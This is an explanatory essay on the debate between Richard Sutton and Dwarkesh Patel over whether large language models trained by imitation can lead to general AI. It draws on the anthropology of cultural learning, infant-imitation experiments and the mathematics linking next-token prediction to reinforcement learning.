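# Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Richard Sutton on imitation and large language models

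## What Sutton argued and what Patel answered

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and receiving a reward that measures how well it did. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay that AI researchers with opposing views quote when they argue with each other. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast of long, fairly technical interviews, many of them with AI researchers, and reminds his listeners that he is not an AI researcher himself.

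On 26 September 2025, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel put to Sutton the common industry view that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a sensible foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Sutton disagreed, saying that LLMs mimic people, whereas intelligence comes from learning by experience. They returned to this point several times without getting much closer to agreement. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), published on 4 October, restates Sutton's case more carefully than Patel had during the interview, then explains where Patel still disagrees.

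### Two ways to learn chess

A chess program can illustrate most of the terms in the dispute. Suppose someone trains it on recorded master games. For each position, the program predicts the master's move, compares its prediction with the recorded move and adjusts itself. Learning from examples that show the right output for each input is called supervised learning. When the examples record what somebody else did, it is also called imitation learning.

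The other way is to let the program play. It gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it adjusts so that the moves that led to wins become more likely. This is RL. Both programs end up with a policy, a rule for choosing a move in each position. They differ in the standard that decides whether a move was good, which for the first program is the master and for the second is the result of the game. (A child at a chess club does some of each.)

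One result per game gives the program little to learn from. Temporal difference learning, Sutton's best-known invention, addresses this by having the program also learn a value function, a running estimate of how the game will end. If the program captures a knight and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that rise of 0.2 reinforces the capture immediately, before the game ends. Sutton used captures in chess to make the same point to Patel, who had asked how anyone learns to build a company when the payoff is ten years away.

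In this example, the actual result of the game is the ground truth, against which the program can check a prediction or a move. What the program has learned from the library before its first real game is its prior. If it can also predict what is likely to follow from each possible move, it has a world model, which Sutton calls a transition model. If it keeps adjusting after every game for as long as people play against it, with no separate training phase, it is doing continual learning.

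An LLM starts out like the first program, with text in place of moves. During pre-training, the first and largest phase, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in mostly human-written text. Its policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to that token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical paper on imitation learning, lists this kind of text generation among the field's applications, along with robotics and self-driving cars. Developers then usually add a phase that is more like the second program. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass tests. After release, the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it.

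### Sutton's five premises

Sutton's case came out piecemeal over the hour. Put in order, it has five premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes this from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of that ability.
2. Predicting text is not a goal, because the prediction does not change the world.
3. Without a goal there is no right answer, so nothing that an LLM absorbs from text can count as a prior.
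4. LLMs do not learn during use.
5. Methods built on human knowledge have always lost, in the end, to methods that scale with computation.

He concludes that LLMs are the wrong place to start, and that building experience on top of them will not rescue them.

The first three form a chain. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton answered: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Someone who sits over a book of old games guessing the moves never wins or loses one, however good the guesses get. The step to the third premise depends on what a prior is. For Sutton it is a first belief about the truth, which requires there to be a truth for later experience to confirm or correct. "Control the centre" is a prior for a chess player because games will show whether it helps. An LLM in conversation says one thing when it might have said another,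 and nothing in its setup, according to Sutton, marks either as right. (Whether text prediction really has no ground truth is a dispute of its own.)

The second premise of Sutton's argument seems the most open to challenge, and Patel challenged it during the interview. Models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel said that such a model surely has the goal of getting mathematics problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, closer to planning with known rules, and that there the models "can have a goal to find the proof". This is a large concession, because the second premise then applies only to pre-training and not to a model that has also gone through RL. Once proofs earn reward, there is a right answer, and what the model learned from human text can be a hint about it, which is all that Sutton asked of a prior. Sutton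 is left with the narrower claim that the empirical world, unlike mathematics, has to be learned from its consequences.

Some of the disagreement is about words. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Sutton uses terms like "goal" and "intelligent" in ways that match neither their definitions nor common usage. One commenter points out that McCarthy's definition does not require the goals to be the agent's own, since a servant can be intelligent. Another thinks that Patel had a scientist or engineer in mind and Sutton an infant. That seems right, since Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and a person who believes that will not find a mathematics medal very interesting. Even if LLMs are unintelligent in McCarthy's sense, the definition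 does not settle whether someone can build an intelligent system out of one.

The fourth premise, unlike the others, is an observation about how companies run their models, and Patel accepts it. Sutton thinks it matters because of what he calls the big world hypothesis: the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how the firm works, which no training set contains.

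### The bitter lesson

The fifth premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge of the subject. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

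Sutton makes four observations about the history of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, it levels off and even holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

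The essay's claim is more qualified than its reputation suggests. Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He put the point more strongly in the interview. He agreed that there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He admitted that his explanation, that people get locked in, was speculation. Later he told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. So the fifth premise is, by Sutton's own account, an induction from a handful of cases. It gives good reason to be suspicious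 of LLMs but cannot by itself show that they will fail.

Patel pointed out that many people cite Sutton's essay to justify scaling up LLMs. Sutton replied that LLMs are an example of the lesson because they used a general method to turn enormous amounts of computation into ability. But he also sees them as a way of putting in human knowledge, the supply of which is limited to what is on the internet, and he expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them. LLMs would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was effective and satisfying until a more general one surpassed it.

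That second half stretches Sutton's 2019 essay somewhat. In the essay, the losing side designed knowledge in by hand, and the winning side included learning from huge training sets, which in speech recognition were recordings of people talking. Counting a corpus of human text as built-in human knowledge goes a step further. That step is defensible, since a method that needs human data can't keep improving once the data runs out, but the chess programmers of the 1990s are not a precedent for it.

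Sutton has kept to his main point since. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about the new company, Oak Lab, he again called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, but he was milder about priors. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," he said. Javed, his co-founder and former student, added that developers could do as much pre-training as they liked, so long as the model went on learning afterwards. Javed did not think developers could simply start updating an existing model with Oak Lab's algorithms; the model would have to learn with them from scratch. Even so, he and Sutton were objecting to how today's LLMs learn, which is far from claiming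 that text can supply no prior at all.

### Patel's restatement and his reply

Patel's first summary of Sutton, which he published with the interview, rested on the fourth premise alone: LLMs cannot learn on the job, so AI needs a new architecture that can, and that architecture will make the special training phase obsolete. The fuller October version starts from the bitter lesson, which Patel reads as advice to find the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably, not just use a lot of it. LLMs do badly by that standard because most of their computation goes into running them for users, and they learn nothing from it. The training phase is also inefficient, since it takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.

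The training material is also limited. Pre-training uses human text, and even the tasks for RL with verifiable rewards are, in Patel's phrase, "human furnished playgrounds" that teach skills people chose in advance. The LLM learns to model what a person would say next, but it needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, so it relies on concepts people already have. Patel suggests on Sutton's behalf that an LLM trained on everything written up to 1900 probably could not have come up with relativity.

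Patel's version of Sutton's argument is fair and in places improves on it; the point about computation in use is sharper than anything Sutton said in the interview. But it leaves out goals, and so omits the first two premises, which Sutton treated as central. The reply mentions goals only once, near the end, as something that enough RL might produce. In effect, Patel replaces an argument about what intelligence is with one about what will scale. The second argument is easier to test, but someone who holds the first could fairly say that he never answered it.

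His general complaint is that Sutton's distinctions are not as exclusive as Sutton makes them. Under it come four claims:

- Human culture depends on imitation. Nobody alive invented the language they speak or the legal system they live under, and taking these over from earlier generations is more like imitation learning than like RL from scratch.
- Imitation learning is continuous with RL. Predicting a token amounts to RL with an episode one token long.
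- A model trained on human text is a good base for learning from experience. It supplies the prior that RL needs to get started on hard problems, and whether to call that prior a world model or a model of humans is a quarrel about words.
- Some fairly simple addition to LLMs may reproduce continual learning. Patel offers this as a guess and calls himself "genuinely agnostic" about the particular techniques.

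Patel's reply depends mostly on his third claim. If it is true, LLMs are a usable starting point even if no animal has ever learned by imitation and even if the likeness between prediction and RL is superficial. The first two claims mainly make the third less surprising.

In the interview, Patel took his argument about culture from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose example was seal hunting in the Arctic, a skill with too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. Sutton said that he thought about it the same way, but that it was still "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Patel's recorded reply restates the argument without mentioning Henrich or seal hunting.

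Patel concedes that Sutton has found "genuine basic gaps" in LLMs that people in the field have stopped noticing: the models do not learn continually, they need far too many examples, and they depend on human data that will run out. He also thinks a method that starts with no human knowledge will probably outperform everything trained before it eventually. He forecasts that LLMs will reach AGI first and then build successors that "will almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

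Sutton and Patel roughly agree on where AI will end up but disagree about whether LLMs are on the way there. Sutton still thinks the industry took the wrong approach. In July 2026 he told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview at a conference in Shanghai, that the industry's focus on human data over the previous eight years had disappointed him. He expected that in another eight years learning from experience would have at least as much standing in the industry as LLMs have now. Patel had already moved some way towards Sutton's view. Two months after his reply, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser, and wrote that if a human-like learner were really close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed".

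## Do humans learn by imitation?

When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." Patel was thinking of the skills that anthropologists study, which a people builds up over many generations, while Sutton was thinking of a baby in its first six months. Evidence about one therefore has little bearing on the other. This section covers the anthropology first because Patel's claim about culture depends on it.

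### Henrich and the cassava problem

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that raw intelligence does not explain how people came to live almost everywhere on Earth. Much of his evidence concerns lost European explorers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells some of these stories, in which fit, educated men starved in Arctic country that the Inuit counted among their richest hunting grounds. The explorers lacked know-how that the locals had inherited and could not work it out before the food ran out. Henrich attributes that know-how to cultural evolution, in which skills and customs gradually change and accumulate as people copy one another selectively and with errors.

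His best-known example is bitter cassava, a starchy root that grows well in poor soil, partly because it contains chemicals that release cyanide and keep insects off. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe. The women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre, then boil the liquid into a drink. The starch and fibre have to sit for two more days before anyone can bake and eat them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

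Boiling alone reduces the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs after years of meals. Henrich imagines a mother who thinks for herself, decides that the recipe is meant to remove the bitterness, and drops the steps that don't affect it. She gains hours a day to spend with her children, but slowly poisons them. Henrich calls the steps she dropped "causally opaque", meaning that the person performing them cannot easily tell what they are for.

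*Joseph Henrich*, Patel's interview from March 2025, discusses how people arrived at the recipe. Henrich says that people rinse the root because it tastes better that way, and some households happen to process their cassava more thoroughly than others. Those households are healthier and raise more children, so their neighbours notice and copy many of their habits, including the recipe. Even young children prefer to learn from healthier and more successful people. Nobody has to know about cyanide for the recipe to spread, although Henrich thinks a practice with a small benefit might need a thousand years to spread this way.

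Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that the Tukanoans take the last steps on faith. For *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they asked Darna Dufour, the researcher whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used, whether the two days of waiting changed the taste. Dufour replied that the mixture ferments, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer. So the hard work has an obvious reward in less bitterness, and the step with the hidden benefit is mostly waiting, which also improves the bread. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste because they grew up with the custom. Still, their objection seriously weakens the idea of blind copying. It affects Patel's argument less, because he needs only the weaker claim that no Tukanoan woman invents the recipe for herself, which Mercier and Morin accept.

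Africa offers a rough test of what happens when people adopt cassava without learning how to process it. The plant arrived there in the 17th century, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, and Henrich told Patel that Africans immediately began eating it poorly processed and getting goitre. The worst outcome is konzo, a sudden and irreversible paralysis of the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, count 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009 and mention an unofficial estimate of at least 100,000 cases by 2000.

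But ignorance of the recipe only partly explains these cases. Nzwalo and Cliff trace epidemics to times of severe food shortage, when people eat under-processed roots and little protein. In Kahemba, a district of the Democratic Republic of Congo where konzo reportedly affects up to 20% of people in certain villages, women soak the roots for three or four nights, dry them in the sun for a day or two and pound them into flour. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they take shortcuts during droughts and when the cassava trade is brisk. These families inherited a working recipe but were too hungry or too rushed to follow it. Their illness shows that skipping steps is dangerous, which is half of Henrich's argument, but it is weak evidence about where recipes come from.

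### Wheels

Psychologists can't rerun the history of cassava, so they study the process in small experiments. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked students in Lille to speed up a wheel rolling down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes with a sliding weight on each. Its speed depended on the weights' distance from the hub and on the position of the wheel's centre of mass. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

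Over 14 such chains, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The physical limit was about 154. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and picked the faster of each pair. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last ones 4.5, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels faster, and students who inherited half of the right theory tended to explore only that half.

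François Osiurak's group in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. Each question had offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong, so students who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have wrongly chosen it a third of the time. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group rebuilt the apparatus and wrote longer tests without that option, and this time understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Speed improved again, and so did the participants' written theories from the first person to the fourth. Better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the picture test were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues call the original design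 flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

The wheel experiment is decent evidence that a chain of people can improve something they understand poorly, but not good evidence that understanding plays no part. It also supports imitation less than it first appears to, because every student made five attempts and saw the wheel's speed each time, which is trial and error. The previous student provided a good starting point. Derex's design did not include a student who made all 25 attempts alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from passing the wheel on.

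### Seals, squirrels and "Paris"

Patel gave Sutton the example of seal hunting to show how much knowledge people inherit. In the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, the hunter finds a breathing hole in snow-covered ice, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out its shape with a curved piece of caribou antler. He covers the hole again, leaving a bit of down to signal the seal's arrival, and when the down moves he drives a harpoon in blind with his whole weight. Cooking the seal requires a soapstone lamp, blubber oil and a wick made from a particular kind of moss. Patel said a person has to learn this from elders, perhaps making small adjustments. Sutton counted all of it as part of the "small thing" on top of trial and error.

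The little that anthropologists report about how Arctic children learned partly supports both Patel and Sutton. *Children and innovation* quotes an ethnographer of the Netsilik, an Inuit people, who saw no formal teaching, only observation and imitation. But it also describes Arctic children as having many toys and places to tinker with them. Whatever young hunters learn from their elders, they still need about twenty more years of practice. Henrich told Patel that at 18, men in hunting societies do not yet bring home enough to feed themselves, and that they hunt best between 36 and 40, although they are fastest in their early twenties.

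Sutton's own case starts with infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. A baby may want to make the sound its mother makes, but it has no example of the action that produces the sound. Sutton said psychologists recognise basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but no basic process of imitation. When Patel brought up school, Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and that nobody should base a theory on it. He said that "squirrels don't go to school" but still learn all about the world.

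Sutton sharpened this argument in 2026 on the Sequoia Capital podcast. He said that when a teacher says the capital of France is Paris, the pupil can repeat it, but the teacher has not told the pupil which muscles to move. Javed added that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a very different sound would come out. The correct muscle commands for Javed's body exist only in Javed, so no teacher could supply them, and the pupil's learning is not literally supervised. In the same conversation, Sutton called transmission from others "extremely important", a larger concession than he had made to Patel.

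This is hard to fault as an argument about muscles, but how far it applies depends on what counts as the learner's output. By the time a child hears about the capital of France, she has been talking for years and can already produce the sound. She learns which word answers the question, and the teacher has told her exactly that. An LLM outputs words directly, with no muscles to control. The argument therefore shows that human learning differs from pre-training at the level of muscle movement, but it leaves open whether people learned much of what they know as ready-made answers.

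### Three kinds of imitation

"Imitation" means at least three different things in this dispute. A learner can receive the correct output, as a neural network does in supervised learning. A learner can observe a result and work out how to produce it, as a baby does with a word. Or a learner can adopt a whole series of steps that others already follow, as a Tukanoan girl does in the kitchen.

Newborns are the most interesting test of whether people ever receive correct outputs for their muscles. A baby cannot see its own face. If it could copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, it would have to be born with a way to translate the sight of a movement into the commands that produce it, and watching would then supply the correct output. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies of 12 to 21 days copied tongue protrusion, mouth opening and other gestures, in two experiments with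 six and twelve infants. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants, testing them at one, three, six and nine weeks with eleven different models to copy. The babies were as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing something else as after seeing a tongue. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that they still show imitation of tongue protrusion. The dispute continues, but the much larger study favours Sutton.

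The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that the translation is learned. Babies watch their own hands move, and adults constantly copy babies' expressions, so the sight of an action and the feel of performing it become linked. In one experiment, Heyes and colleagues trained adults to move the little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, watching one finger move activated the muscles of the other. This would be surprising if the mapping were fixed and inborn. If Heyes is right, then Sutton is correct that imitation is built on ordinary learning. Imitation could still be important, just as reading is important even though it is learned.

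An experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) distinguished copying a result from copying a method. They showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick, and included some actions that did nothing useful. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see which actions were useless, they skipped those and went for the reward. The children copied the useless actions with both boxes.

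The chimpanzees were cleverer with this box, but their approach would have been disastrous with cassava. In the extracts from the University of Notre Dame, Henrich reports that people go on copying useless steps when they are alone, when they think the experiment has finished, and even when the experimenter has told them not to. The habit grows stronger with age if the task is obscure enough, and people in the Kalahari, whose communities lived by foraging until recently, show it at least as much as Western students. Sutton had allowed that humans might imitate in "some extreme cases", but a child copying useless steps with a plastic box is hardly an extreme case.

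Other animals also inherit practices. *Does culture shape hunting behavior in bonobos?* mentions killer whales, some populations of which hunt seals while others hunt fish. Biologists think these specialities are cultural, with the young learning a difficult technique from the adults around them. Only humans seem to accumulate such practices over time. Henrich told Patel this is because brain tissue for learning from others uses a lot of energy and is useful only if the others know something worth learning, so most species never begin to accumulate them.

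Patel's claim is sound for inherited practices, then, and Sutton's is mostly sound for correct outputs. Patel partly concedes this in his reply. He writes that people absorbing their culture are neither predicting the next token nor collecting a well-defined reward, and suggests that supervised learning may turn out to resemble human cultural learning in the way that planes resemble birds. The comparison is good, but if a plane need not flap like a bird, then birds don't prove that the plane will fly. Human culture shows that a learner can benefit enormously from what others already know, but we have to look at LLMs to find out whether next-token prediction is a workable way to do so.

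### Where new knowledge comes from

One objection is that imitation only passes on skills that someone already has. The first person to catch a seal had no one to copy, so on this view all real discovery must happen by some other means.

Henrich's answer is that people make mistakes when they copy. Once a technique is good, almost any deliberate change makes it worse, and custom discourages tinkering. He told Patel about researchers who questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The men understood some of the mechanics but could not say how a different wood would perform, because they had only ever made the bow they had learned to make. Mistakes still happen. Most do harm, but a few are useful, and these spread if people prefer to copy whoever is doing well. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of laboratory work like the wheel experiments,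 finds that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to produce improvement. Other cultural evolutionists give thought a larger role. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes many people with modest powers of invention who each add or choose a little and together outdo any single genius.

This answers the objection for a population, though in a way that Sutton could welcome. The errors become knowledge only because their consequences separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones, as when one family stays healthy and another falls ill. That is trial and error spread over many households and centuries, and Patel himself had suggested to Sutton that culture as a whole might be doing something like RL. The individual benefits because most of the trials are over before she is born.

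### What evolution supplies

The squirrel has a similar advantage. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and Tesla, responded to the Sutton interview in October 2025 with an essay called "Animals vs Ghosts". He gave the example of a newborn zebra, which can stand and follow its mother within tens of minutes because evolution has already built most of the skill into its brain. If it began by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards, a lion would kill it. Karpathy regards pre-training as a crude substitute for that inheritance, one that produces something more like a ghost of human writing than an animal.

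Henrich's own example comes from one of the lost expeditions he discusses, whose camels escaped in Australia and left descendants that still roam the interior. They can smell water a mile away, and their guts detoxify plants that would poison a person. In the models Henrich described to Patel, the best way to acquire knowledge depends on how fast the environment changes. If it changes slowly, genes can carry the knowledge. If it changes very fast, each individual has to learn afresh, because the previous generation knows nothing useful. Copying one's elders is advantageous when the rate of change is between these extremes.

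Squirrels are born with instincts, which makes them a weaker model for AI that starts from nothing. This does not quite make the case for imitation, because those instincts came from natural selection, which is very different from copying text. The comparison supports the more limited conclusion that animals that learn well from experience start with a great deal already in place.

Near the end of his reply, Patel also says that evolution performs "meta-RL", a slow outer process in which survival is the reward and the result is an animal that itself learns from rewards. That animal can then imitate selectively. LLM developers work in the opposite order. They first build a model that only imitates, then apply RL in the hope of producing a coherent agent with goals.

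It may matter whether a learner has goals before it starts imitating. Henrich's learners want something before they copy anyone, and they are selective about whom they copy. A model in pre-training has no such preferences and learns to predict whatever text its developers give it, whether the source is careful or careless. Patel concedes that adding goals after pre-training may not work.

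## Is predicting text a form of reinforcement learning?

Patel first made this argument to Sutton in the interview. He said that early in training, an LLM guesses one token and sees another, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong, so "in some sense" the model is doing RL with a very short horizon. Sutton answered that the model learns from training data, which it will never have in normal life. In his recorded reply, Patel dropped the qualification: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL." An episode in RL is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess. Patel said that here the episode lasts a single token, and the model receives a reward "in proportion to how well it predicted the next token". This claim is precise enough to check with basic calculus.

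### One token, learned two ways

Suppose an LLM is given the text "For breakfast she had" and the next token is "kippers". Let p be the probability the model gave to "kippers". Pre-training raises log p by changing the weights along its gradient, ∇log p, the direction in which log p increases fastest. By the rule for differentiating logarithms, ∇log p = ∇p / p.

The same sentence can also be an RL problem. The model draws one token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token is "kippers" and 0 otherwise. It draws "kippers" with probability p, so its average reward is p, and RL follows ∇p. Rearranging the rule above gives ∇p = p × ∇log p. Both methods push the weights in the same direction, but the average RL update is only p times as large.

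If p is 0.01, text prediction makes a full-sized adjustment every time the sentence comes up. RL makes no adjustment on about 99 tries out of 100, because the reward is 0. On the remaining try it makes exactly the adjustment that text prediction would have made. The average is one hundredth of the size. (Developers usually subtract a typical reward from each result, which changes the individual adjustments but not their average.)

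For a single token, then, Patel is right. Over a whole training set, the factor p matters because it varies from token to token. Text prediction makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model gave low probability, while one-token RL makes almost no update on them. The two methods also lead to different policies. If 60% of such sentences continue with "toast" and 40% with "porridge", a model trained on log p does best by matching those probabilities, which would be rewarded 52% of the time. A model trained on the reward does best by always answering "toast", which is rewarded 60% of the time.

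Patel's own description of the reward doesn't quite fit RL either. A reward for how well the model predicted scores all its probabilities at once, as one might score a weather forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain. In RL, the learner commits to an action and is rewarded for that action. If the forecast itself counts as the action, the learner can calculate what reward every other forecast would have received, so it has no reason to try them, as it would in trial-and-error learning.

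### The formal link

Researchers had worked out versions of this link before Patel's reply, mostly for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pre-trained model further to predict the tokens of selected good answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that supervised fine-tuning is RL with a reward of 1 for matching the example, except that each update is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the example. They regard that multiplier as a fault because it becomes enormous when p is tiny, and they cancel it by multiplying by p, which takes one line of code.

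They then trained five small models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after corrected fine-tuning. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score, while corrected fine-tuning raised it from 15.9% to 27.1%. The factor Patel leaves out when he says "just" can evidently matter a great deal.

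It would be a poor way to pre-train a model, though. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out that the corrected update is close to zero when p is close to zero. A new model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts by giving each one a probability of around 0.00001, so it would learn almost nothing. The Qwen model had already learned a good deal of mathematics, so it could ignore examples to which it gave a low probability without much harm.

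Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two differently, treating supervised fine-tuning as raising a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are rare. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) goes through the proof. It starts with answers recorded from an earlier policy, keeping only the successes. A new policy's success rate can be calculated by weighting each of these answers by u, the new policy's probability of giving it divided by the old policy's. Since u is never smaller than 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the new policy's success rate. Apart from a constant, supervised fine-tuning maximises this bound. The bound is exact when the two policies are the same and gets looser as they differ more.

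This result depends on the curation. If somebody has already removed the answers that failed, copying the rest is a way of pursuing success. Developers filter pre-training text for quality, but nobody has checked every sentence against the facts, so the lower bound applies only to the model's success at agreeing with writers.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) further support Patel's link between imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). In *Beyond Imitation*, they prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. When they extracted these rewards and used them for RL, the model followed instructions better than before. But the rewards came from the demonstrations, not from any outcome.

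Patel also says that imitation learning is "continuous" with RL, and this wording is easier to defend than "just". *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case where every reward is +1 and the examples come from a fixed source independent of the model. A developer can change the rewards or the source gradually, for example by letting the model write its own answers and training it on those that pass a test. If the developer also penalizes the failures, the method is plainly RL. Pre-training is at the opposite end, since it uses other people's examples and no test.

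### How much a learner finds out

In the breakfast example, the model doesn't have to find "kippers" on its own, because the text reveals it whatever the model guesses. In RL, a learner that draws the wrong token finds out only that it was wrong. Patel makes a similar point about RL with verifiable rewards, estimating that an LLM learns about one bit per episode, even though an episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

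Seeing a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 provides log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. Learning only whether a single guess was right provides much less on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong and the model already gave that outcome a high probability.

| Probability of the correct token | Average RL update, relative to text prediction | Information when the text reveals the token | Average information from a mark of right or wrong |
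|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |

A pass-or-fail reward therefore provides at most one bit per episode on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. Patel's estimate overstates how much information RL gets from hard tasks, where the model usually fails.

But bits measure how surprising a token is, not how useful it is. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that an unlikely token may contain valuable new information, or may just be the writer's preferred phrasing or a mistake. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model equally strongly either way. Most of the 6.6 bits in "kippers" are about one woman's breakfast, and a mathematician could easily find a single bit more useful if it showed whether a proof was correct.

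### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During pre-training, the model's predictions don't affect the text that comes next. If the model favours "toast" where the text has "kippers", the passage still continues from "kippers". Li and colleagues add that this remains true when the training is rewritten as RL on tokens sampled from the model, because a human still wrote all the text before each sampled token. But when people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

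The chess program that learned from recorded master games has the same problem. Masters rarely give away a queen on the tenth move, so the recordings include few positions that follow such a blunder. A program that makes this blunder reaches a position its training barely covered, where it is more likely to blunder again.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how many mistakes this can cause. If a learner errs at an average rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters, then over T steps on its own it may make up to T²ε mistakes on average. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes. The worst case is a learner that, in the expert's situations, errs only on the first step. It has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong there, which averages 0.001 per step over the 100 steps, but if it goes wrong it never recovers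 and makes 100 mistakes.

The remedy is to let the program play and ask the master what to do in the positions it actually reaches. If a learner trained this way can recover from a slip within a move or so, the total falls to about Tε, or 0.1 mistakes. This is still imitation learning, because the master provides the correct moves. Practice in situations the learner itself has created keeps the errors from compounding, and that practice does not require a reward. RL includes it automatically, but an episode one token long does not. Such an episode also needs no value function, since there is no later result to estimate. Patel's "short horizon" therefore removes most of what Sutton spent his career on.

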